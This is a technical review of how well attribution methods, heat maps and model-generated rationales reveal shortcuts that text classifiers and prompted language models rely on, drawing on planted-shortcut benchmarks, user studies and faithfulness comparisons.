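Developers often want an explanation to reveal a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a proper reason for it. Some sentiment classifiers, for example, largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". Nobody knows in advance which shortcuts an ordinary classifier learned, so it is hard to check whether an explanation found them. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, solved this by planting their own shortcuts.

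### Three rules

The researchers added made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1" to the classifier's vocabulary. They then sampled texts from existing datasets, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each label by one of three rules:

- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a particular third token is also in the text.
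- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the label is 0 if "#0" comes first and 1 if "#1" comes first.

In the last two rules, the tokens are at most 50 positions apart. The researchers also put one token of the pair into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that neither token alone would predict the label. The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger.

They used film-review sentences (SST2), IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. They trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM for each combination of dataset and rule.

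Two checks confirmed that the classifiers had learned the rules. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, every classifier trained with it was at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. The planted tokens must therefore determine the predictions on the test texts, although the checks do not show how much a classifier relies on each of two tokens.

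### Scoring the rankings

Bastings and colleagues ranked the tokens of each text by attribution score and used two measures. With $G$ as the set of planted tokens that make up the shortcut and $k$ as their number, precision for one text is

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|\text{top}_k \cap G|}{k}$$

Mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked planted token. If the two tokens of a pair rank 1st and 30th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 30. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank equal to $k$.

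Precision therefore measures a top-k rationale of exactly the right length, which a developer who doesn't know the rule wouldn't know. Mean rank indicates how long the rationale would have to be to include the shortcut.

The table shows precision on IMDB. Integrated Gradients uses a mask token as the baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
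|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, the simple gradient with the L2 norm is clearly best, with precision of at least 0.99 for every rule on the other two datasets. Averaging the same gradients instead of taking their norm gives very poor results. For the LSTM, the L2 norm finds only about half of the tokens in a two-token shortcut. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry information directly past a layer, make its gradients less noisy.

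A method that finds an easy shortcut can still miss a harder one. Gradient times input always finds a single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision falls to 0.35 when the token is a shortcut only in a certain context. Precision also depends on a method's settings. For BERT on SST2, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zeros to mask tokens raises single-token precision from 0.29 to 0.71. All the results come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

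LIME's mean rank for the context rule on IMDB with BERT is 97, which is surprisingly high for a precision of 0.77. If LIME always ranks at least one of the two tokens in the top two, it ranks both there in 54% of reviews. In the other 46%, the missing token would have to rank about 208th on average, whereas random scores rank a single token about 120th in the LSTM's version of these reviews. LIME may therefore give the missing token a negative score, which sends it to the bottom of the ranking. The L2 norm avoids this because it is never negative.

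Attribution is not guaranteed to find a shortcut. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, may do no better than random guessing at identifying spurious features. The proof shows only that such methods can fail, so it is consistent with the near-perfect single-token results on IMDB.

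### Less obvious shortcuts

A made-up token that always determines the label is an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names instead. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor into some positive reviews and another into some negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, but when the actor linked to the opposite label replaced the original name, accuracy fell from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones.

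The researchers then tested whether attribution scores could distinguish the planted name from a random name in the same review. LIME did this better than Integrated Gradients. The researchers' own method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to input tokens, separated the two more widely than LIME.

That method also tends to score the later tokens of a word higher. In the rating "4/10", it scores "10" above "4", because the sentiment becomes clear only after both numbers. A rationale with k = 1 would show only "10", which by itself suggests a very good review.

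### What perfect scores could show

Bastings and colleagues scored token rankings rather than displays, so we have to work out separately what the three forms could show a reader. Suppose a classifier follows the ordered-pair rule. Its logit for label 1 is 3 if "#1" comes before "#0", −3 if the order is reversed, and 0 if either token is missing. In a text where "#1" comes first, each token has a Shapley value of 1.5, the average of the 3 it adds when the other token is already present and the 0 it adds when the other is absent. All other words score 0, so the ranking is perfect.

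A top-k rationale with k = 2 contains both tokens. Listing them by score loses their order in the text, while printing them in text order shows readers "#1 #0" but not that the order matters. To discover that, readers would have to compare texts in which the same two tokens come with opposite predictions. For the context rule, they would also need texts where "#0" appears without the other token and isn't highlighted.

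A contiguous rationale of k tokens can contain both planted tokens only if they are less than k positions apart. In a 200-token review, if all pairs of positions up to 50 apart are equally likely, a two-token span can contain both in 2% of cases, a 20-token span in 41% and a 40-token span in 80%. Even when a 40-token span contains both, its other 38 tokens are irrelevant. When a span misses one, the reader sees a single planted token among neutral words and may mistake it for a single-token shortcut. Spans are better suited to phrases such as "3 out of 10", where the evidence is contiguous and "3" alone means little.

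A heat map gives both planted tokens the same colour wherever they are but, as with "not bad", does not show that they act together. A classifier that adds 1.5 to the logit for each token, in either order, would have the same heat map. Swapping the tokens would leave that classifier's logit at 3, whereas with the planted shortcut it changes the logit to −3. A heat map has an advantage over a signed top-k rationale when an attribution method wrongly gives a planted token a large negative score, because the heat map still colours the token strongly while the rationale leaves it out.

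Some shortcuts do not depend on particular words. A classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another may predict that it does whenever the two share most of their words. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that even a successful attribution method would then highlight every token, and readers would not see that the overlap was the reason.

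### Can people find an unknown word?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to find planted words in IMDB reviews. In one version, the researchers inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive training reviews. In another, they replaced names in positive reviews with six common first names. In a third, they made male pronouns a sign of positive reviews and female pronouns a sign of negative ones. The students knew that certain words were correlated with the labels, but not which ones.

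Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of planted word and a different type of explanation. They saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could test their guesses by giving the model new text. The explanations were highlights from Integrated Gradients, a list of the training reviews that had most influenced the prediction, and the same kind of list with the influential words highlighted.

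| Explanation | Correctly identified words | Queries to the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlights in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlights in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Highlights in the misclassified review led students to fewer than a third of the planted words. Highlights in training reviews worked better, perhaps because they could see the same words recur in reviews with the same label. But nine people are too few for a precise comparison, and there was no group without explanations. Students using the best method also made the most queries, so the extra testing may explain some of its advantage.

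The scores may have been part of the problem. Bastings and colleagues criticise this paper for averaging gradients over embedding dimensions, a setting that did badly with BERT in their tests. Better scores might have helped the students even with the same display.

The same paper tests a shortcut that nobody planted. In 100 IMDB reviews containing numerical ratings, reversing the rating changed the classifier's prediction in 34% of cases. The top five words from Integrated Gradients included a number from 1 to 10 in 78% of the reviews, compared with 1.7% for random selection. A top-k rationale would therefore often contain the clue, but the researchers did not test whether readers would recognise an isolated number as a rating.

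### Predicting and editing

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, had people interact with classifiers that distinguish genuine from fake hotel reviews. People are about 60% accurate at this task, while a linear model reached 88% and BERT reached 90%. Participants were therefore unlikely to have strong ideas of their own about which words mattered.

The 173 participants first guessed how the classifier had labelled a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence, without changing the experience it described. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff. The classifier's prediction and confidence updated as they typed.

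Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews. Highlights appeared only during training, so the test measured what people had learned from them. Control groups had the same access to the classifier but no explanations.

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses about the classifier's output. Average accuracy was between 53% and 61% in every group, and LIME's estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.5 percentage points. *Evaluating Explainable AI* had found a similarly uncertain effect for LIME on text, a gain of 1.0 point with an interval of ±9.6 points. Neither result rules out a modest benefit.

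The differences were clearer for editing. The next table gives each explanation's effects in percentage points, compared with the control group. A flip is an edit that changes the classifier's prediction.

| Classifier and explanation | Flips, training | Flips, test | Reduction in confidence, training | Reduction in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, its own coefficients | +29.3* | +2.6 | +13.8* | +2.9 |
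| BERT, LIME | −0.5 | −4.4 | −0.3 | −2.9 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | +8.8* | +1.2 | +6.7* | +1.0 |
| BERT, coefficients of a linear imitation | +17.1* | +7.3 | +11.7* | +5.0 |
| BERT, the same coefficients plus a word list | +25.6* | +18.7* | +19.1* | +14.3* |

*Statistically significant at p < 0.05.

Integrated Gradients highlights helped people edit reviews while they were visible, but the benefit almost disappeared once they were removed. Even the linear model's exact coefficients had little lasting effect. Arora and colleagues call the 2.9-point gain in the test phase significant at the 0.05 level, but their table marks it as significant only at 0.1, and the confidence interval includes zero.

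For BERT, only the explanation that included a word list had a clear lasting benefit. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT's predictions on 13,700 other reviews, then showed participants the 20 words it associated most strongly with each class, along with highlights based on its coefficients. In the test phase, when participants could no longer see the list, about 18% of their insertions and 17% of their deletions still involved words from it. The list summarised BERT's behaviour across many reviews, while the highlights applied to one review at a time.

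People followed the highlights even when these marked less useful words. With LIME, 67% of the words participants replaced first were among the 20% most strongly highlighted, the highest share for any explanation. But replacing these words reduced BERT's confidence less than replacing those highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the linear imitation.

The study did not plant any shortcuts, so it cannot show whether participants identified a particular cue. It also gave the same general kind of highlights to every group, so it did not compare heat maps with top-k words or spans.

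Later work has added more evidence about what people want from highlights than about whether they find shortcuts. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which also concerns fake reviews, the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Experiments that use language models in place of readers may not show whether people find shortcuts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation and solve the classification task themselves, so their success may not carry over to human readers.

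### Collecting evidence across texts

Debugging tools can also show people patterns from the whole training set. In Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni's *FIND* (2020), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk examined the features learned by convolutional networks, which detect short phrases. Each network had 30 features, each shown as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most. If workers judged a feature irrelevant to the task, the researchers disconnected it from the output and retrained the final layer.

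This improved classifiers trained on biased or otherwise unsuitable data. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues prefer it to correcting explanations one prediction at a time, because local corrections can together make the classifier worse overall. The word clouds contain phrases of two to four words, so they can show a short ordered phrase but not a pair of words at opposite ends of a review.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for the rule itself. A language model proposes patterns as small tests that a program can run on any text, such as checking whether it contains a negation. The program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. When the classifier seems to rely on a pattern, another language model removes it from individual texts while preserving their meaning, and the program measures how the prediction changes.

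For BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, this method confirmed nine of ten candidate shortcuts, including word overlap and negation. RoBERTa, a similar classifier, relied on only six. A rule of this kind could state that "#0" must come before "#1", which none of the three displays can show. But the method can confirm only patterns that the language model proposes.

### Evidence from images

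The most direct evidence that explanations can miss unknown shortcuts comes only from images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in image data and found that the explanations they tested were ineffective when users did not know what to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a planted cue when it did not. Bastings and colleagues' measures cannot detect this kind of false alarm, because all their test classifiers use the shortcut.

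Another limit is that neither a heat map nor a rationale can highlight something missing from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a coloured patch in training images so that a classifier would misjudge some sheep. A heat map of a misclassified sheep highlighted mainly the animal, because the patch was not in that image. The same could happen with text if a classifier relies on a word's absence, for instance by labelling any review without "#1" as negative.

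## Large language models used as classifiers

A large language model can label a text without the fine-tuning that a model such as BERT needs. The user describes the classes in a prompt and asks the model to choose one. Attribution methods still apply, but they explain a generated token and score every token in the prompt, including the instructions. The user can also ask the model to pick out the words that led to its answer.

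### The label as a generated token

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) has models classify film reviews by starting the answer with a letter, "a" for negative or "b" for positive. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the softmax divides the probability among thousands of possible openings. For example, "a" might get 0.10, "b" 0.30, and other openings such as "The" the remaining 0.60. If deleting a word changes these to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the probability of "b" has halved because other openings have become more likely, but "b" is still three times as probable as "a", so the classification is unchanged.

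The difference between the two logits avoids this problem, because the other tokens cancel out:

$$z_b - z_a = \log \frac{p_b}{p_a}$$

The difference between the two log-probabilities is 1.10 both before and after the deletion. Brandl and Eberle instead measure the difference between the two probabilities, which would fall from 0.20 to 0.10 here. A label of several tokens, such as "not enough info", needs a rule for combining its tokens' scores.

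### Setting the prompt aside

Suppose a prompt contains the review "the acting is not bad and the music is lovely", and an attribution method gives 5.0 to the marker that opens the prompt, 1.2 to the letter "b" in the answer options, 1.1 to a line break, 0.9 to "positive" in the options, 0.8 to "not", 0.7 to "lovely" and zero to everything else. With k = 2, the top-k rationale is the opening marker and the letter "b", neither of which comes from the review.

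A program should exclude the special markers, instructions, class definitions and answer options before it selects a rationale. It should also calculate percentages from the review alone, since 10% of a 60-token prompt is six tokens but 10% of the review is one. A contiguous rationale should not cross the boundary between the review and the instructions.

A heat map also needs the review's scores separated from those of the rest of the prompt before scaling. Dividing by the norm of all the scores gives "not" 0.15 and "lovely" 0.13, so both words look almost colourless. Dividing by the norm of the review's scores alone gives them 0.75 and 0.66. Printing the total for the rest of the prompt, here 8.2, would still show readers that most of the attribution lies outside the review.

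Erasure tests have to leave the instructions in place because they define the task. The "empty" text is then a prompt with no review in it, and the model may still assign a high probability to one label.

### Asking the model for its own rationale

Brandl and Eberle compared three kinds of rationale: words that people marked, words that the model named, and post-hoc attributions. They used four open-weight models without fine-tuning them (Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with 8 billion each, and Mistral with 7 billion). The tasks were to classify sentiment in film reviews, detect signs of forced labour in news articles, and determine whether statements from Wikipedia support or contradict claims about climate change. The reviews included Danish and Italian translations.

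For the reviews and articles, the model first chose a label and, if the label was correct, received a second prompt asking for its rationale. This prompt set a maximum number of words for reviews, but for articles it asked for every part that showed evidence and set no limit, so the lengths were not strictly matched to those of the human rationales.

The researchers measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

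$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which the two selections agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if they were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model each select four tokens out of 20 and have two in common. The F1 is 0.5 and kappa is 0.38. If each selects ten and they have five in common, F1 is again 0.5 but kappa is 0, because that much overlap is expected by chance. Unequal lengths still affect kappa. If the person selects eight of the 20 tokens and the model selects only four of those eight, kappa is only 0.55.

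| Task | Tokens per text | Classification F1 | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, English | 21 | 0.98–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| News: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
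| Climate statements | 200 | 0.40–0.54 | 0.12–0.24 |

The ranges cover the four models. Agreement is higher where the evidence contains obvious keywords, such as "hours" for overtime. The figures for climate statements are low partly because the task is difficult, since even human annotators reached an average kappa of only 0.36 with each other.

### Was the faithfulness comparison fair?

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked tokens step by step and recorded the difference in probability between the correct answer and the alternative. They controlled for length by comparing the methods with the same fraction of the text masked. The attributions came from gradient times input and from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

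The models' own rationales caused the steepest fall over the first 5–10% of tokens, and Brandl and Eberle conclude that these rationales are more faithful than the attributions. But the listed words were unranked, so the researchers ranked them by repeatedly masking whichever ones lowered the probability difference most. The attributions kept their original order. This gave the models' rationales an advantage, because their order was chosen using the same quantity that the test measures. Chrysostomou and Aletras's search for the best rationale has the same circularity.

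With the invented classifier, the masking order affects whether the prediction becomes negative. The logit for the full review is 3. Starting from the list "not", "bad", "lovely", a greedy search masks "not" first, then "lovely", then "bad", and the logit goes from 3 to 0 to −2 and back to 0. Masking the same words in the order "bad", "lovely", "not" gives 2, 0 and 0. The final rise from −2 to 0 in the greedy search resembles what Brandl and Eberle found in the news articles, where the probability difference dropped and then recovered. They suggest that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of the remaining evidence.

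Masking the models' words in random order instead produced a smaller fall with no pronounced dip. A fairer comparison would apply the same greedy search to the attributions' top words, counting only words in the article.

### Do formatting tokens really matter?

Structural tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens it, often received the highest attribution scores. Brandl and Eberle also counted how many of the top 5% of tokens from each source were formatting tokens. The table shows the percentages for articles about abuse of vulnerability.

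| Model | Human rationales | Model's own words | LRP attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Mistral | 2.4 | 1.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

Attributions select far more formatting than people do, but formatting makes up 11.8% of all tokens in the news articles. Mistral's attributions contain clearly more than that share, Llama's and Qwen3's contain slightly more, and Gemma's contain less than a random selection would. These counts may not be exactly comparable because each model splits text differently. Much of the difference between attributions and human selections arises because people, like the models, select phrases, which contain little formatting. Attributions also pick out isolated names and source labels such as "Reuters".

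A high score for the opening marker may not be an error. Brandl and Eberle note that models need such tokens for their internal processing, so the output may depend on them. But the same marker opens every prompt, so it cannot explain why the model answered "yes" for one article and "no" for another. If the marker adds 4 to the logits of both answers and a word in the article adds 2 to "yes" alone, an explanation of the "yes" logit ranks the marker first, while an explanation of the difference between the logits gives the marker 0 and the word 2.

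Line breaks and source labels vary between articles, so they could affect the classification. Masking them separately and comparing the effect with that of masking the same number of random tokens would show whether they do. The published masking curves cannot show this because they use a greedy ordering.

There is separate evidence that attribution scores for language models can be wrong about what a model used. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes tests in which the model's answer reveals its source. For example, a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, or contains two statements that contradict each other, and the answer matches only one of the conflicting claims. Widely used techniques, including gradient-based ones, were poor at indicating which source the model had used. The position of the relevant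 text and the length of the context affected all the techniques tested. A high score near the start or end of a long prompt may therefore partly reflect position.

### Prompted rationales before and after fine-tuning

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, that attributions are more faithful than words the model names. They tested 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on three datasets with human rationales. These were e-SNLI, which contains sentence pairs; FEVER, in which the model checks a claim against evidence; and MedicalBios, in which it identifies a medical occupation from a short biography.

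To match lengths, the researchers asked the model for exactly as many words as people had marked in each text, and took the same number of words with the highest attribution scores. They then masked the selected words and recorded the flip rate, the percentage of texts whose predicted label changed. They included misclassified texts, and repeated the tests after fine-tuning the models on each task.

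| Model and words masked | e-SNLI, before | e-SNLI, after | MedicalBios, before | MedicalBios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, model's own | 1 | 16 | 19 | 9 |
| Mistral, gradient times input | 0 | 41 | 28 | 17 |
| Mistral, random | 0 | 27 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 2, model's own | 1 | 33 | 21 | 14 |
| Llama 2, gradient times input | 2 | 46 | 37 | 17 |
| Llama 2, random | 1 | 27 | 16 | 5 |
| Llama 3, model's own | 15 | 22 | 37 | 16 |
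| Llama 3, gradient times input | 23 | 46 | 29 | 19 |
| Llama 3, random | 18 | 28 | 5 | 1 |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral and Llama 2 were close to guessing on e-SNLI, and masking every word of the input changed none of their predictions. Llama 2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. The near-zero rates for these two models therefore can't be used to judge the rationales. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that this kind of collapse explains why earlier studies found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks.

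After fine-tuning, gradient times input did better than the words the models themselves named, for every model and on all three datasets, including FEVER. On e-SNLI, the words named by Mistral and Llama 3 did worse than random words. For Llama 3 on MedicalBios, for example, attention flipped fewer labels than the words the model named (11% against 16%), so the paper's broader claim that attribution methods win in every case does not hold for every method. Human rationales had a higher flip rate than the best method in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, although people had marked reasons for the correct label, not for the model's prediction.

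Fine-tuning may also have made prompted rationales worse, because it trained the models to produce labels, not explanations. On e-SNLI, the F1 between the words Llama 3 named and the human rationales fell from 43 to 30 after fine-tuning, while the F1 for gradient times input rose from 45 to 49. On FEVER, the words the open models named matched the human rationales less well than random words did, except that Llama 3 came close to the random level after fine-tuning. This may be partly because models sometimes return the wrong number of words or words that are not in the text.

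The MedicalBios results before fine-tuning are closest to Brandl and Eberle's conditions, because the models were already at least 83% accurate. The studies disagree less here: the words Llama 3 selected had a higher flip rate than those selected by gradient times input, as expected from Brandl and Eberle's conclusion, but the reverse was true for Mistral and Llama 2.

The remaining differences are mostly in the tests. Brandl and Eberle analysed only correct answers, reordered the model's words by their effect, and allowed structural tokens in the prompt to rank highest in the attributions. Fayyaz and colleagues masked words in the classified text without reordering them and counted only changes of label. Neither study shows that one kind of rationale is generally more faithful. None of the open models had more than 12 billion parameters, and Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge that larger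 ones might follow the instructions better. GPT-4 Turbo's words matched human rationales best on every dataset, but the researchers did not test whether those words were faithful.

### Scores from small amounts of noise

Masking a word in a prompt can produce unfamiliar input, just as it can for a fine-tuned classifier. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, try to limit this by adding random noise to a token's embedding instead of removing the token. For each token, the program searches for the largest amount of noise, $k_i$, at which the model still generates its original output. It then takes the smallest of these limits, $k_{\min}$, adds that amount to each token in turn, and records the fall in probability:

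$$s_i = p(X) - p(X_{i,\,k_{\min}})$$

If the answer stays the same with noise up to 0.4 on "not", up to 0.7 on "lovely" and higher on the other words, the program tests every word at 0.4. That is the limit for "not", and the scores show how sensitive the answer is to the same noise on the other words. The search assumes that once noise has changed the output, more noise will not change it back, which is not guaranteed. The method is also slow. With ten search steps, a 60-token prompt needs 600 model runs for a single noise pattern, plus 60 to compute the scores, compared with 61 for leave-one-out erasure.

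Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared Noiser with nine other methods on six language models, using Zhao and Aletras's soft erasure measures. The results are logarithms of each method's score relative to random scores, so zero means no better than random. On short factual completions, Noiser averaged 1.81 and the next best method, gradient times input, averaged 0.59. Noiser also had the best average on the other two tasks. But soft erasure partly corrupts embeddings, much as Noiser does, and can favour methods whose scores are larger. Noiser's advantage may therefore be smaller on other tests.

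None of the three tasks was classification. To use Noiser with a prompted classifier, one would have to define a change of output as a change of label. Otherwise, the search could stop when the model merely starts its answer with a different word. Structural tokens could also cause trouble, because if the opening marker tolerates very little noise, it sets $k_{\min}$ for the whole prompt, and the noise may be too weak to distinguish the words of the text.

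### Pairs of words and pairs of spans

For inputs with two parts, such as a claim and its evidence, Sun describes two kinds of explanation that show which words affected the prediction in combination. A token-pair explanation scores every pairing of a word from one part with a word from the other. In one example, the phrase "Rodney King riots" appears in both the claim and the evidence. A heat map would colour "Rodney" in both places, whereas a token pair shows that the match between them counted towards the prediction.

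Span pairs link phrases instead. Louvain community detection finds groups of strongly connected words in a network where the token-pair scores are the connection strengths. A span pair's score is the average of its token-pair scores. In the same example, "the most populous county in the USA" pairs with "Los Angeles County", which is easier to interpret than "USA" paired with "California".

Sun compared token pairs and span pairs with single-token explanations on SNLI and FEVER, keeping the number of distinct tokens equal. The models were fine-tuned BERT and BART, so the results may not carry over to prompted language models. Comprehensiveness, the share of predictions that changed when an explanation's tokens were removed, was highest for single tokens in seven of 12 comparisons and for token pairs in the other five. Span pairs never scored highest, probably because their phrases include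 words that contribute nothing to the prediction. Span pairs did better on sufficiency, and they matched human-marked interactions more closely than token pairs did.

These explanations take more effort to read. A 14-word premise and an eight-word hypothesis have 22 single tokens to score but 112 token pairs. A top-three list has three words if the items are single tokens and up to six if they are token pairs. The span pair about Los Angeles alone has ten words.

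Sun measured complexity without human readers, using the entropy of the scores:

$$-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

Four items with equal scores have an entropy of 1.39. If one item has 70% of the total and the others have 10% each, the entropy is 0.94, which counts as simpler. By this measure, single tokens and span pairs were easier to understand than token pairs. But entropy depends only on how the scores are distributed, so a ten-word span pair counts as one item, as a single word does.

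Sun's definition also requires the two halves of a pair to come from different parts of the input, so it would not link "not" and "bad" within one review. Extending the definition to pairs within a text would reveal that link, but a pair score alone would not show whether their order matters, as it does in an ordered-pair shortcut.
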